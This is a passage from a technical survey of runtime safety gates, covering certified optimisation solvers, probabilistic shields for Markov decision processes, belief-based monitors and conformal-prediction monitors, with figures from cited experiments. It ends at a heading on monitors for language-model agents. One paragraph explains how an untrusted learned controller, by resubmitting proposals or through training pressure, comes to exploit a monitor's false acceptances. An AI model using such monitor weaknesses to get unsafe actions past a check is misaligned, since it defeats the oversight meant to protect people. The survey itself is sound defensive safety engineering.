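Nearly every solver lets engineers set a maximum number of steps. Wu and colleagues call this a "cheating" way to certify execution time, because it bounds the time without guaranteeing the quality of the answer. In the tank example, a solver stopped after its second step for the proposal 3 returns 1, and the tank overflows. With $n = 100$, the certified interior-point solver takes 438 steps. After half of them, its error bound is still about 0.01, which is 10,000 times the intended tolerance.

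For safety, the gate's plan only has to satisfy all the constraints, including the one on its final state. The rest of the plan is then a safe way to continue from the next state, so safety follows by the usual induction. If such a plan is not the closest to the proposal, the gate interferes more than necessary, which affects performance but not safety.

Whether it is safe to stop early therefore depends on the type of solver. A *primal* active-set solver, such as the one Arnström and Axehill analyse first, starts from a plan that satisfies every constraint and keeps them satisfied at each step. Engineers can stop it at any time and use its current plan, provided they can supply a safe plan to start from. A *dual* solver, like the one in the pendulum experiments, normally satisfies all the constraints only when it finishes, as does an interior-point method that starts from an infeasible point.

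The gate can check any solver's result by running the planned actions through the model and testing every limit, with the same margins for disturbances as in the optimisation problem. For the car's 41-period plan, this takes about 120 multiplications and some comparisons. If the plan passes, it does not matter how the solver found it, so engineers no longer have to prove the solver correct. If it fails, the gate uses its fallback.

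*Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) describes a filter whose first solution can be safe without being the safe action closest to the proposal. The filter treats every barrier condition that the proposal violates as an equation and solves these equations directly. A simple test then shows whether the result is the closest safe action. In a simulation with two obstacles, the direct solution sometimes satisfied all the conditions but failed this test, and the filter then searched through the possible sets of active constraints. Designers who need only safety could skip this search whenever the direct solution satisfies every condition.

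The complete filter took 17 µs on average, while a standard solver took 658 µs, 39 times as long. The actions they computed differed by less than one part in ten million. But the filter's slowest call took 3.8 ms, more than 200 times its average. The solver's slowest call took 20 ms, so the filter was only five times faster in the slowest case.

### Nonlinear plants and approximate solutions

For a nonlinear plant, the optimisation problem may have many local solutions, and a solver can fail to find a safe plan even though one exists. That failure is safe if the gate then uses a fallback, but it makes the filter more conservative than necessary. The bounds on the number of solver steps also no longer apply. Engineers can instead approximate the plant by a linear model around the current plan and solve one quadratic program per period. The model then changes every period, so the certified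 interior-point solver is suitable but the active-set analysis is not. The certificate covers only the quadratic program, so engineers have to bound the error of the linear model separately.

In recent experiments, nonlinear filters were still far too slow for short control periods. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts where a four-legged robot puts its feet so that the robot avoids obstacles. On an external computer, each optimisation took about 200 ms for plans of six steps and about 400 ms for plans of eight. The walking policy runs at 50 Hz, so up to 20 of its control periods pass before it receives new footholds. With the longer plans, the filter intervened less aggressively.

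The paper points out that the robot stays stable even when the optimiser is slow, because the policy can keep following the last footholds. Following them does not protect the robot from an obstacle that has moved, however. If something changes just after an optimisation starts, the robot may not react for 800 ms, the time two optimisations take.

A predictive filter can still require less computation than planning everything by optimisation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) combines a learned planner with such a filter for a car that drifts around curves. During an 18-second drift, the combination needed 3.6 times less computation on average than a planner based on model predictive control. The filter also reduced the learned planner's average sideways error by 26 percent.

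Engineers can also replace the solver with an approximation prepared offline. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) does this for plants that follow different linear models in different regions, such as a pendulum that can hit an elastic wall. The approximate filter uses only basic arithmetic and comparisons. In a simulation of a building's heating, it needed up to 100 times less computation than the exact filter and followed the target temperatures about as well.

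A neural network of fixed size can do the same job, but its errors may break a constraint that the exact solution satisfies. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* offers a learned version of its filter for very short control periods. The safety violations caused by the approximation are bounded, but only the exact version has the full guarantee.

Designers can avoid this loss by training the network to output a complete plan and having the gate test that plan in the model before using it. The network is then another untrusted component, and its mistakes make the system use the fallback more often. The whole check takes the fixed time of the network plus the fixed time of the test.

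## Shields for random environments: stored tables and online lookahead

Most of the gates described so far keep the plant safe against every disturbance within a fixed limit. In some environments, a gate this strict would block every action. For example, a robot that shares narrow corridors with other vehicles can rarely avoid a collision if all of them behave as badly as possible. But if designers know how likely the other vehicles are to make each movement, they can model the environment as a Markov decision process and build a shield that limits the probability of an accident.

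### The lowest risk after each action

Let $V(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state $s$, assuming the safest possible choice at every later step. It is 1 in an unsafe state. Elsewhere,

$$V(s) = \min_a Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the risk of taking action $a$ now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. A program called a *model checker* usually finds $V$ by *value iteration*, which sets $V$ to 0 in every safe state and then applies the equation repeatedly. After $h$ rounds, $V(s)$ is the lowest probability of an accident within $h$ steps.

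*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example that one can picture as a drone crossing three zones. In each of the first two zones, the drone can take a short cut with a 10 percent chance of a crash or a detour with no risk. In the third, the chance of a crash is 10 percent whatever the drone does. In the second zone, the total risk over the rest of the trip is therefore 0.1 for the detour and $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$ for the short cut. The first zone has the same two values, because the drone can still take the detour in the second.

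The classical shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues applied to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), allows an action only if the controller can then avoid an accident with certainty. None of the drone's actions meets this standard. Jansen and colleagues therefore built shields with a relative threshold in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). Such a shield allows action $a$ if

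$$\delta\,Q(s,a) \le V(s),$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The drone may take both short cuts, since half of 0.19 is less than 0.1.

An absolute threshold would allow every action with a risk of at most some $\lambda$. But if even the safest action exceeds $\lambda$, the shield blocks everything and the plant has no action left. The relative rule avoids this deadlock because the safest action always passes, but it does not limit the risk itself:

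| Lowest possible risk | Highest risk allowed with $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

The relative shield is thus most permissive in the most dangerous states. If the lowest possible risk is 0.5, it allows an action that is certain to cause an accident. If the lowest possible risk is zero, it blocks every risky action, whatever the value of $\delta$. Heck and colleagues found this in all their test environments.

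### Storing the shield or computing it on the way

A precomputed shield stores the allowed actions for every state, so the online check is a single lookup. To keep the table small, designers leave out everything that does not affect safety. In Pac-Man, for example, a player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Jansen and colleagues left the dots out of the safety model, which reduced it from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. With one bit for each of four directions, a full table for $10^{12}$ states would still take 500 GB.

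*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposes computing the shield during operation, and only for states the plant may soon reach. The method suits machines that do not have to decide at every moment. For instance, a robot that has entered a corridor has no choice to make until the next junction, so the shield analyses the options there while the robot travels.

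The online shield starts by listing where the other vehicles could be when the robot reaches the next junction, with the probability of each case. It then follows all possible choices for another $h$ turns, calculates the risk of each corridor the robot could take next, and applies the relative rule. The model contains no loops because every turn increases a counter, so one backward pass through the states is enough. The deadline is now the time to the next junction, which may be much longer than a control period.

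However, the shield calculates one risk for each corridor, averaged over all the places the other vehicles might be. Suppose another vehicle has a 10 percent chance of entering the left corridor, where it would certainly hit the robot, and the right corridor always has a 5 percent risk. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows both corridors. If the other vehicle is in the left corridor when the robot arrives, the shield still allows the robot to enter that corridor.

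Könighofer and colleagues reduce this problem by recalculating the shield whenever another vehicle makes a choice, if enough time remains. The new calculation can reuse most of the old one because only the starting state has changed, not the probabilities. The average remains a problem if the other vehicle chooses too late for this.

#### The Snake experiment

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors to collect apples, and a snake that collides loses. The shield had to keep the learning player from colliding with its opponent. For each horizon from 10 to 29 steps, they timed 200 shield computations on a laptop processor, with snakes of length 10 and 15.

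Up to a horizon of 17, every measured computation took less than one second, but this is not a proved bound. At a horizon of 20, the average was still below a second, but the slowest computation took about three seconds. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 the slowest computations took minutes. The length of the snakes made little difference to the time, although the number of possible positions grows exponentially with length. Online shielding can therefore handle a very large environment as long as the plant can reach only a small part of it within the horizon.

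With a horizon of 15, the shielded player never lost a game by colliding while it was learning. After training, it won about 96 percent of its games, compared with 54 percent for a player trained without a shield.

Könighofer and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Jansen and colleagues, in which precomputing a shield with a horizon of 10 took about six hours on an ordinary laptop. The maps were of similar size, but the comparison is loose. The earlier game had four opponents, and the offline program simplified its task by computing a shield for only one of them and combining the results online. The six-hour computation also covered every state and was needed only once, while the online shield has to repeat its work at each junction. At one second per decision, the online shield's total computing time would exceed six hours after 21,600 decisions. The newer experiment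 shows that online shielding can work where a full table is impractical, but the ratio of six hours to one second doesn't measure how much more efficient it is.

### What a finite horizon misses

Könighofer and colleagues limit the horizon partly because the probability of an accident over unlimited time is often 1. If $V$ is 1 in every state, the relative rule treats careful and reckless actions alike. But like other finite-horizon checks, a shield that looks only $h$ steps ahead may allow an action that makes a later accident unavoidable.

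Suppose a snake that cannot turn around enters a dead end 20 squares long. With a horizon of 15, the shield calculates a risk of zero and allows the move. Könighofer and colleagues exclude permanent dead ends by requiring every corridor to lead to another junction, although an opponent's body might still block a corridor.

The error comes from treating every state at the end of the horizon as safe. Designers can instead give each of these states a stored number $\bar V(s)$ that is never lower than its true risk $V(s)$. A backward calculation that starts from these numbers also never underestimates the risk over unlimited time. A safe terminal set, like the one in a predictive safety filter, is the special case where $\bar V$ is 0 in the states where a fallback is safe forever and 1 everywhere else. The square 15 steps into the dead end is outside the set, so the shield calculates a risk of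 1 for the move and blocks it if another corridor is safe.

Designers can compute a rough risk estimate $\bar V$ offline from a simplified model, as long as the estimate is never below the true risk. Online lookahead then makes the estimate more precise. A longer lookahead horizon takes more time but never makes the estimate less precise.

### Small risks that add up

Even with the exact $V$, a shield that judges each decision separately may allow too much risk overall. If the drone takes both short cuts, its total risk is

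$$1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%.$$

An absolute threshold of 20 percent would not prevent this. When the drone chooses each short cut, the risk from that point on is 19 percent, so the shield allows both. It doesn't count the risk the drone has already run.

The total risk is much larger over long runs. At ten steps a second, an independent risk of $10^{-4}$ per step gives about a 97 percent chance of at least one failure in an hour.

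A fixed limit per step would have to be about $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ to keep the risk for the hour below 1 percent. This would be very conservative, because it would rule out a larger risk in a difficult moment even if the earlier steps had carried almost none.

#### A risk budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a remaining risk level $r$ to each state. At the start, $r$ is the total risk that designers are willing to accept. Whenever the controller chooses an action, it also assigns a new level $r(s')$ to every state that could follow. The shield allows the choice only if

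$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,r(s') \le r \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(s') \ge \bar V(s')\ \text{for every } s'.$$

Suppose the drone starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first short cut, the crash has a level of 1, so the level $r'$ in the second zone must satisfy $0.1 + 0.9r' \le 0.2$, which means $r'$ can be at most 0.111. The second short cut needs a level of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. With that short cut blocked, the total risk is 19 percent. If the drone takes the detour first, it keeps the whole budget and may take the second short cut.

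The level works like a stochastic barrier certificate, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting level.

The shield needs an upper bound $\bar V$, but ordinary value iteration approaches $V$ from below. If designers stopped it too early, it might give a risk of 0.01 for the third zone instead of 0.1. The second short cut would then seem to need a level of only $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$, and the drone could take both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use *interval iteration*, which calculates lower and upper bounds and stops when they are close. They also require that in every state at least one action does not increase $\bar V$ on average, so the shield never runs out of allowed actions.

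The shield was tested on learning agents in several simulated environments. The largest was a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, whose safety model had more than 100,000 states. The agent was allowed at most a 1 percent risk of being caught over 1,000 steps, or about one in 100,000 per step. In every environment, the shielded agent stayed within its risk limit both during training and afterwards. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly in two environments where the direct route was too dangerous.

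If every step has some unavoidable risk, no budget below 1 can last forever. Designers then have to set a budget for a limited time, such as an hour, and include the remaining time in the state, which makes the table larger.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

In the budget method, the controller states how it will divide the risk among possible futures. A gate that receives only proposed actions doesn't have this information. Heck and colleagues prove that such a gate cannot both guarantee a limit on the probability of an accident and let every safe controller act without interference.

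In their example, an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the accident limit is 50 percent. A controller that chooses the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but one that chooses it in both always has an accident. When the agent proposes the fatal action in the first room, the gate has no information about what it would have done in the second. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with a safe controller, but a gate that allows the fatal action in both rooms does not enforce the limit.

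Classical shields avoid this problem because their limit is zero, so the gate must block a fatal action in either room. A gate with a higher limit must divide the risk between the rooms in advance. Many divisions are safe, but each one excludes some safe controllers.

Heck and colleagues choose the division from the controller's past behaviour. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through recorded decisions one at a time, each with the history that led to it, and adds a decision to the allowed list only if the worst controller the extended shield permits would still be within the limit. Because each addition uses up some of the allowed risk, the order of the records affects the final shield.

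The program can also start without records and extend the shield between runs. The shield blocks a risky decision the first time the controller proposes it, but may allow it in a later run. Heck and colleagues show that extending the shield after every step, instead of between runs, can break the guarantee. In the two-room example, the program could start allowing the fatal action in whichever room the agent happened to reach. Each extension is safe by itself, but the resulting rule allows the fatal action in both rooms.

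In one experiment, a simulated delivery drone followed a controller that ignored safety and would have crashed with a probability of 24 percent. The limit was 20 percent. Heck and colleagues compared several shields:

| Shield | Crash probability | Actions allowed | Checks per second | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 0% | 21% | 2,700 | 2 MB |
| Relative, with a fixed allowance added to the lowest risk | 24% | 100% | 2,600 | 2 MB |
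| Built from records before operation | 20% | 66% | 1,600 | 229 MB |
| Extended between runs | 16% | 54% | 700 | 432 MB |
| Built from records, ignoring history | 5% | 24% | 1,200 | 194 MB |

The relative shield allowed every action and exceeded the limit. The two shields that used the history stayed within the limit and allowed far more actions than the strictest shield, but needed over 100 times as much memory. The Python prototype ran 700 checks a second, an average of 1.4 ms per check, including the simulation. Each check in the two history-based shields has to solve a linear program.

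Ignoring history saves memory in some environments. In a model of power management, ignoring history reduced the extra memory from 391 MB to 27 MB and made the shield slightly more permissive. In the drone model, however, it made the shield almost as strict as one that allows only the safest actions.

### Compressing a stored shield

Neighbouring states often have the same allowed actions, so a table with a separate entry for each state wastes memory. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that computes shields for plants with continuous states and then compresses the shields. It divides the state space into a grid, finds the allowed actions for each cell and merges neighbouring cells with the same actions into larger rectangular regions. The result is a *decision tree*, which finds a state's region by comparing one state variable at a time with a fixed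 number. The tree gives exactly the same answers as the original table.

| Plant | Cells before | Regions after | Time to compute | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

A balanced tree with 2,972 leaves needs about 12 comparisons. Real trees may be less balanced, but designers know the longest branch before operation, so they can easily bound the running time. Decision diagrams can save more memory by storing identical parts of a tree only once.

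Designers can sometimes save more by choosing better variables. The bouncing-ball shield must make a player hit the ball often enough to keep it bouncing. Brorholt and colleagues needed only 1,300 cells when they described the ball by its energy and speed instead of its height and speed. The tool computed this shield in five seconds and compressed it to 79 regions.

The compression is exact, but the original table may be wrong. The tool determines which cells the plant can reach from a given cell by simulating only a few starting points, such as three per variable, so it may miss a dangerous path that starts between them. Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested the shields statistically. For the ball, none of 10,000 simulated two-minute runs ended in a violation, which puts the probability of failure at no more than 0.053 percent per run with 99 percent confidence. If this limit applied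 to every two-minute period, the risk over an hour could still be about 1.6 percent. A safety guarantee would require reachability calculations that cover every point in each cell.

### Sampling and learned probabilities

A gate can also estimate the risk of an action online by simulating many random futures. The running time depends on the number and length of the simulations, not on the size of the state space. If the simulated plant follows a fixed fallback after the proposed action, the true accident rate of these simulations is at least $Q(s,a)$, because the fallback can't be safer than the safest possible controller.

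Sampling takes more simulations when accidents are rare. If $N$ simulations contain no accident, the risk is at most about $3/N$, with 95 percent confidence. The gate therefore needs about 30,000 simulations per action to confirm a risk of $10^{-4}$, and about 11 million to confirm the $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ needed for a 1 percent risk per hour. The 5 percent chance of error applies to each check separately, so a guarantee for the whole hour would need even more simulations. Heck and colleagues mention a less direct use of lookahead, in which a shield removes dangerous branches from a planner's search tree and gives the planner a statistical guarantee.

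All these calculations rely on the model's probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each exact probability with a set of possible values. Every controller that passes the shield is safe for all the values in these sets. The paper combines the shield with methods that learn the sets from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

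The amount of data needed can be a serious obstacle. By a standard statistical bound, estimating one probability to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,000 observations of the same action in the same state. With fewer observations, the sets are wider and the shield has to block more actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead updates the shield as the agent learns more about the process.

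The calculations also assume that the shield knows the current state. If observations arrive late, it needs something like the delay-resilient shields of Cano Córdoba. If a perception system gives only a set of possible states, the full table grows exponentially with the number of distinguishable states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests computing entries online only for the sets that occur.

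## Predicting violations when the state is uncertain

The shields in the previous section look up the risk of an action in a known state. A real gate has only sensor readings, and one reading may fit several states with very different risks. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an autonomous aeroplane about to land while a maintenance vehicle waits near the runway. The aeroplane's perception system sometimes misreports the vehicle's position, and more often from far away. A monitor has to estimate the collision risk from all the reports so far and decide whether the aeroplane should abort the landing.

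ModelPlex monitors allow for readings that are wrong by a limited amount. The monitors in this section use the probability of each error instead.

### Updating a belief

Suppose first that probabilities describe everything that can happen, including what the controller does. The model is then a *hidden Markov model*. It gives the probability $P(s' \mid s)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ and the probability $O(z \mid s)$ of observing $z$ in state $s$. The monitor stores a *belief* $b$, which assigns a probability to every state. After each observation $z$, it calculates a new belief:

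$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s')\sum_s b(s)\,P(s' \mid s)}{\sum_{\hat s} O(z \mid \hat s)\sum_s b(s)\,P(\hat s \mid s)}.$$

The sum over $s$ predicts the next state, $O(z \mid s')$ gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The monitor then calculates the risk

$$R = \sum_s b(s)\,r(s),$$

where $r(s)$ is the probability of a violation within the next $h$ steps from state $s$. These values do not depend on the observations, so a model checker can compute them offline. Only the belief update and the weighted sum remain for the gate to do online.

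An example adapted from van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, has a car that may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road:

| Current state | Next: dry | Next: icy | Next: off the road | $r(s)$ for one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Icy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Off the road | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sensor recognises a dry road but reports "icy" in both other states. The car starts on a dry road. If the next reading is "icy", the belief is 0.9 for ice and 0.1 for off the road, and the risk is $0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.325$.

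After a second "icy" reading, the weight for ice is $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$ and the weight for off the road is $0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.325$. Dividing each by their sum, 0.55, gives probabilities of 0.41 for ice and 0.59 for off the road, and the risk rises to 0.69. By then the car has probably left the road. A monitor with a threshold of 0.3 raises the alarm one reading earlier, when there is a 90 percent chance that the car is still on the road. If the monitor kept only the most likely state, it would report a risk of 0.25 after the first "icy" reading, which is below the threshold, and would not raise the alarm.

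The update uses each transition once and needs a few more operations per state. For a model with 1,000 states and 4,000 transitions, that is about 7,000 operations, or 0.7 ms on a 100 MHz chip at ten cycles per operation. If the program always goes through every transition, each observation takes the same amount of work, so engineers can easily bound the running time. Junges and colleagues note that exact fractions get longer as observations accumulate. A monitor can use fixed-length numbers instead if it rounds the probabilities up, which keeps the estimate cautious but makes it less accurate over time.

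### Moving the belief update offline

Suppose the monitor in the car example should raise an alarm when the probability that the car has already left the road exceeds 0.25. This probability is 0.1 after one "icy" reading and 0.59 after two in a row, and a "dry" reading resets it to zero. The monitor can therefore check whether the last two readings were both "icy" instead of computing the belief.

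Van der Maas and Junges describe a program that finds such rules in the form of a finite automaton. A learning algorithm proposes an automaton, and a verifier searches for a sequence of observations that the automaton misclassifies. The learning algorithm uses any such sequence to improve its proposal. The process ends when the verifier proves that the automaton correctly classifies every sequence up to a fixed length.

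At run time, the monitor does one table lookup per observation. An automaton with 200 states and 100 possible observations needs 20,000 entries, or 20 KB. The offline work is much harder because checking whether an automaton is correct is coNP-complete, and all known algorithms for this take exponential time in the worst case. The prototype still produced monitors with over 100 states for models with thousands of states, and proved them correct for up to $10^{22}$ observation sequences.

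### Choices that no probability governs

Designers may know how often a sensor fails but have no basis for assigning probabilities to a driver's decisions. Assigning probabilities to the untrusted controller's actions is also a problem, because the guarantee would then depend on the controller behaving as expected, which a gate is supposed to avoid. A Markov decision process can include these choices without assigning them probabilities. The monitor then has to report the highest risk that any combination of choices could produce, given the observations.

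The monitor must now track more than one belief, because different choices lead to different beliefs. Junges and colleagues prove that the number of beliefs can grow exponentially with the size of the model. In their example, the plant enters each of $n$ pairs of states with probability $1/n$. Within each pair, a choice that the monitor cannot observe determines which of the two states the plant is in. Every belief therefore assigns $1/n$ to one state in each pair, which gives $2^n$ possible beliefs. With 20 pairs, a model of 41 states produces about a million beliefs after three observations.

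A monitor can discard a belief that is an average of others, because its risk never exceeds the highest risk among them, now or after later observations. But no belief in this example is an average of others. Discarding other beliefs is unsafe in general, since a belief with a low risk now may have the highest risk after the next few observations. Setting small probabilities to zero is also unsafe. In another example, the monitor drops a state with a probability of 1/4. The next observation is possible only from that state, so the monitor wrongly treats the observation as impossible.

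#### Model checking the observation sequence

Junges and colleagues avoid storing beliefs by building a new model that contains one copy of the original model for each observation so far. In the last copy, each state leads to a "violation" state with probability $r(s)$ and otherwise to a "safe" state. Any path that contradicts an observation goes back to the start. A model checker then finds the choices that make "violation" most likely, and the resulting probability is the highest possible risk.

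Sending paths back to the start has the same effect as conditioning on the observations. In the car example, let $p$ be the probability that the car has left the road after two "icy" readings. Paths that fit both readings and end off the road have a total probability of 0.325. With a probability of 0.45, the road is dry at the second reading, which contradicts the observation, and the path starts again. Therefore

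$$p = 0.325 + 0.45p,$$

which gives $p = 0.59$, the same as the belief update.

The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the number of observations. But every observation adds another copy, so memory use keeps growing. At ten observations a second, an hour of operation would produce 36,000 copies.

Junges and colleagues tested both methods on a laptop with 50 random observation sequences per model, and stopped a run if any update took more than a second. After 100 observations, the results were:

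| Model | States | Runs completed, beliefs | Slowest update | Runs completed, model checking | Slowest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 20,910 | 50 | 10 ms | 50 | 110 ms |
| Airport, sensor with two modes | 41,820 | 0 | – | 50 | 330 ms |
| Robot with a limited battery, sensor with two modes | 90,145 | 50 | 230 ms | 50 | 170 ms |
| Robot near another with a hidden aim | 377,101 | 50 | 20 ms | 49 | 60 ms |
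| Robot with a limited view of another | 2,161 | 1 | 10 ms | 50 | 320 ms |

Both methods handled the largest model easily, but the smallest was almost impossible for the method that tracks beliefs. Difficulty depends on how many states fit the observations and how strongly the open choices affect the belief. The times exclude runs that took more than one second, so they are not upper bounds.

For the larger airport model, only 11 of the 50 runs reached 500 observations with the exact solver. A faster iterative solver, which approaches the answer step by step, completed all 50, averaging 0.9 seconds per sequence. For the robot with a limited view, however, it completed only 36 of the 100-observation runs, while the exact solver completed all of them. Unlikely observation sequences are numerically difficult, especially for iterative solvers. This is a serious weakness in a safety monitor, because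 unlikely observations often signal that something has gone wrong.

### Shields under partial observation

A monitor only estimates risk, but a shield also has to decide which actions to allow. Weighting the lowest possible risk $V(s)$ of each state by the belief can greatly underestimate the danger. Suppose a robot has to go through one of two doors, with a trap behind one of them, and cannot find out which. Whichever door hides the trap, the other is safe, so $V$ is zero in both states and the weighted risk is also zero. But the robot has to guess, so it has a 50 percent chance of falling into the trap.

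The error comes from assuming that the controller will know the state when it makes later choices. A correct shield must consider only strategies that use the available observations, and Junges and colleagues point out that this is a different problem from monitoring. If the shield must exclude accidents completely, it can track the set of possible states and allow an action only if some observation-based strategy that starts with it is safe for every state in the set. With 20 states that the sensors cannot tell apart, there are about a million such sets, so a full table soon becomes impractical.

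Designers can avoid this problem by choosing in advance a fallback that uses only observations. Offline, they calculate the risk of taking each action in each state and then following that fallback. Online, the gate averages these risks, weighted by the belief. If the model is correct and its state includes anything the fallback remembers, this average is never lower than the lowest risk the robot could achieve. If the fallback is to stay in place, the gate can let the robot approach the doors but not go through either one.

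### Learning the model from data

All these calculations depend on the model's probabilities. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn an interval for each probability from simulated runs. Their monitor reports the highest risk possible for any values within these intervals. The learning program searches for observation sequences whose highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, then samples more runs similar to those.

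If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the monitor never reports a lower risk than a monitor with a perfect model would. The intervals converge to the true values as the number of runs grows, but they are not guaranteed to contain them after any particular number of runs. In a test with two robots, the interval monitor almost never underestimated the risk, while a monitor that used single estimated probabilities underestimated it for almost half the sequences.

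This caution makes the interval monitor slower. On a model with 2,161 states, it took 20 ms per estimate, compared with 1.8 ms using single probabilities. A regression model trained directly on observations took 0.003 ms, and a neural network with conformal prediction, the method described next, took 1.6 ms. Both were less accurate, and Skurka and colleagues attribute the conformal monitor's poor results to its design for plants without random behaviour. On an airport model with 10,760 states, none of the methods gave accurate estimates.

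### Conformal prediction

Engineers who have recorded runs but no model can train a network to predict the plant's path and then measure its errors. *Conformal prediction* turns these errors into a threshold. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies it to properties in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for conditions with time limits. One property requires an F-16 to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds.

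For each path, the *margin* is the lowest altitude minus 750 m. Offline, the engineers take $k$ calibration flights that they did not use for training. For each flight, they subtract the true margin from the predicted one, so a positive score means that the prediction was too optimistic. They sort the scores and choose as their threshold $C$ the score in position

$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

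where $\delta$ is the error rate they are willing to accept. With 99 flights and $\delta = 0.05$, $C$ is the 95th smallest score. Online, the monitor accepts a flight only if the predicted margin is greater than $C$. This takes one run of the network and one comparison.

The method works if the calibration flights and the new flight are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $k+1$ scores, so it is at most $C$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Lindemann and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that the flights are independent and come from the same distribution.

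Calibration used 5,680 flights and testing used 100. The new score was at most $C$ in 96 of the test flights, and no flight that the monitor accepted went below 750 m. In a simulated lane-keeping task with 200 calibration runs, the monitor wrongly accepted one of 100 test runs for one controller and none for the other.

A second version of the method calculates an error bound for every future state, helping engineers see which part of a property is at risk. But it has to divide $\delta$ among all the predicted steps. For 200 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, each step may have an error rate of only 0.00025, so the method needs at least 3,999 calibration runs to give any finite bound.

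#### A guarantee on average

The error rate is an average over all situations, so it can be higher in some of them. Suppose 90 percent of flights are over flat ground, where the score never exceeds $C$, and 10 percent are over mountains, where it exceeds $C$ half the time. The overall error rate is 5 percent, as promised, but over the mountains it is 50 percent.

The guarantee can also allow more than 5 percent of accepted flights to violate the property, because the 5 percent limit applies to the share of *all* flights that the monitor accepts and that then violate it. If the monitor accepts only 10 percent of flights, up to half of those could violate the property. The limit covers only one prediction at a fixed time, so the risk of at least one error grows when the monitor runs in every control period.

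#### When the gate changes the data

A gate that acts on these predictions can make the calibration data unrepresentative. If engineers record the calibration runs without a gate, the data contain few cases of sudden full braking. In operation, the gate brakes whenever the monitor raises an alarm, so the car spends more time in situations that are rare in the calibration data. The predictor's errors may then exceed $C$ much more often than they did in the calibration runs.

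The untrusted controller can also adapt to the monitor's rejections. Suppose the monitor accepts each dangerous proposal with a probability of 5 percent, and the controller makes a new proposal after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 dangerous proposals passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. The controller can come to exploit these errors without hostile intent, because training that penalises rejected proposals favours those the monitor wrongly accepts.

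*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses differences between the calibration data and the conditions in operation. For a simple correction, engineers assume that the probability of any event changes by at most $\varepsilon$. If they calibrate for an error rate of $\delta$, the rate in operation is then at most $\delta + \varepsilon$. To stay within 5 percent when $\varepsilon$ is 3 percent, they calibrate for 2 percent. The value of $\varepsilon$ is hard to justify when a gate intervenes often or a controller adapts to the gate.

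Engineers can also record new calibration runs with the gate switched on. But if they use these runs to choose a new threshold, the gate will intervene at different times and the data will change again. They can avoid this by fixing the threshold before testing the complete system on fresh runs. If none of 300 independent runs ends in a violation, the risk per run is at most about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, as long as the controller does not change afterwards.

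Another approach is to bound the perception error instead of the error in the predicted path. Zheng and colleagues mention conformal bounds on perception error that vary with the state. Such bounds could differ between mountains and flat ground. They would also be less sensitive to the gate's interventions if the error depended only on the current state and not on how the plant got there.

### Monitors for language-model agents

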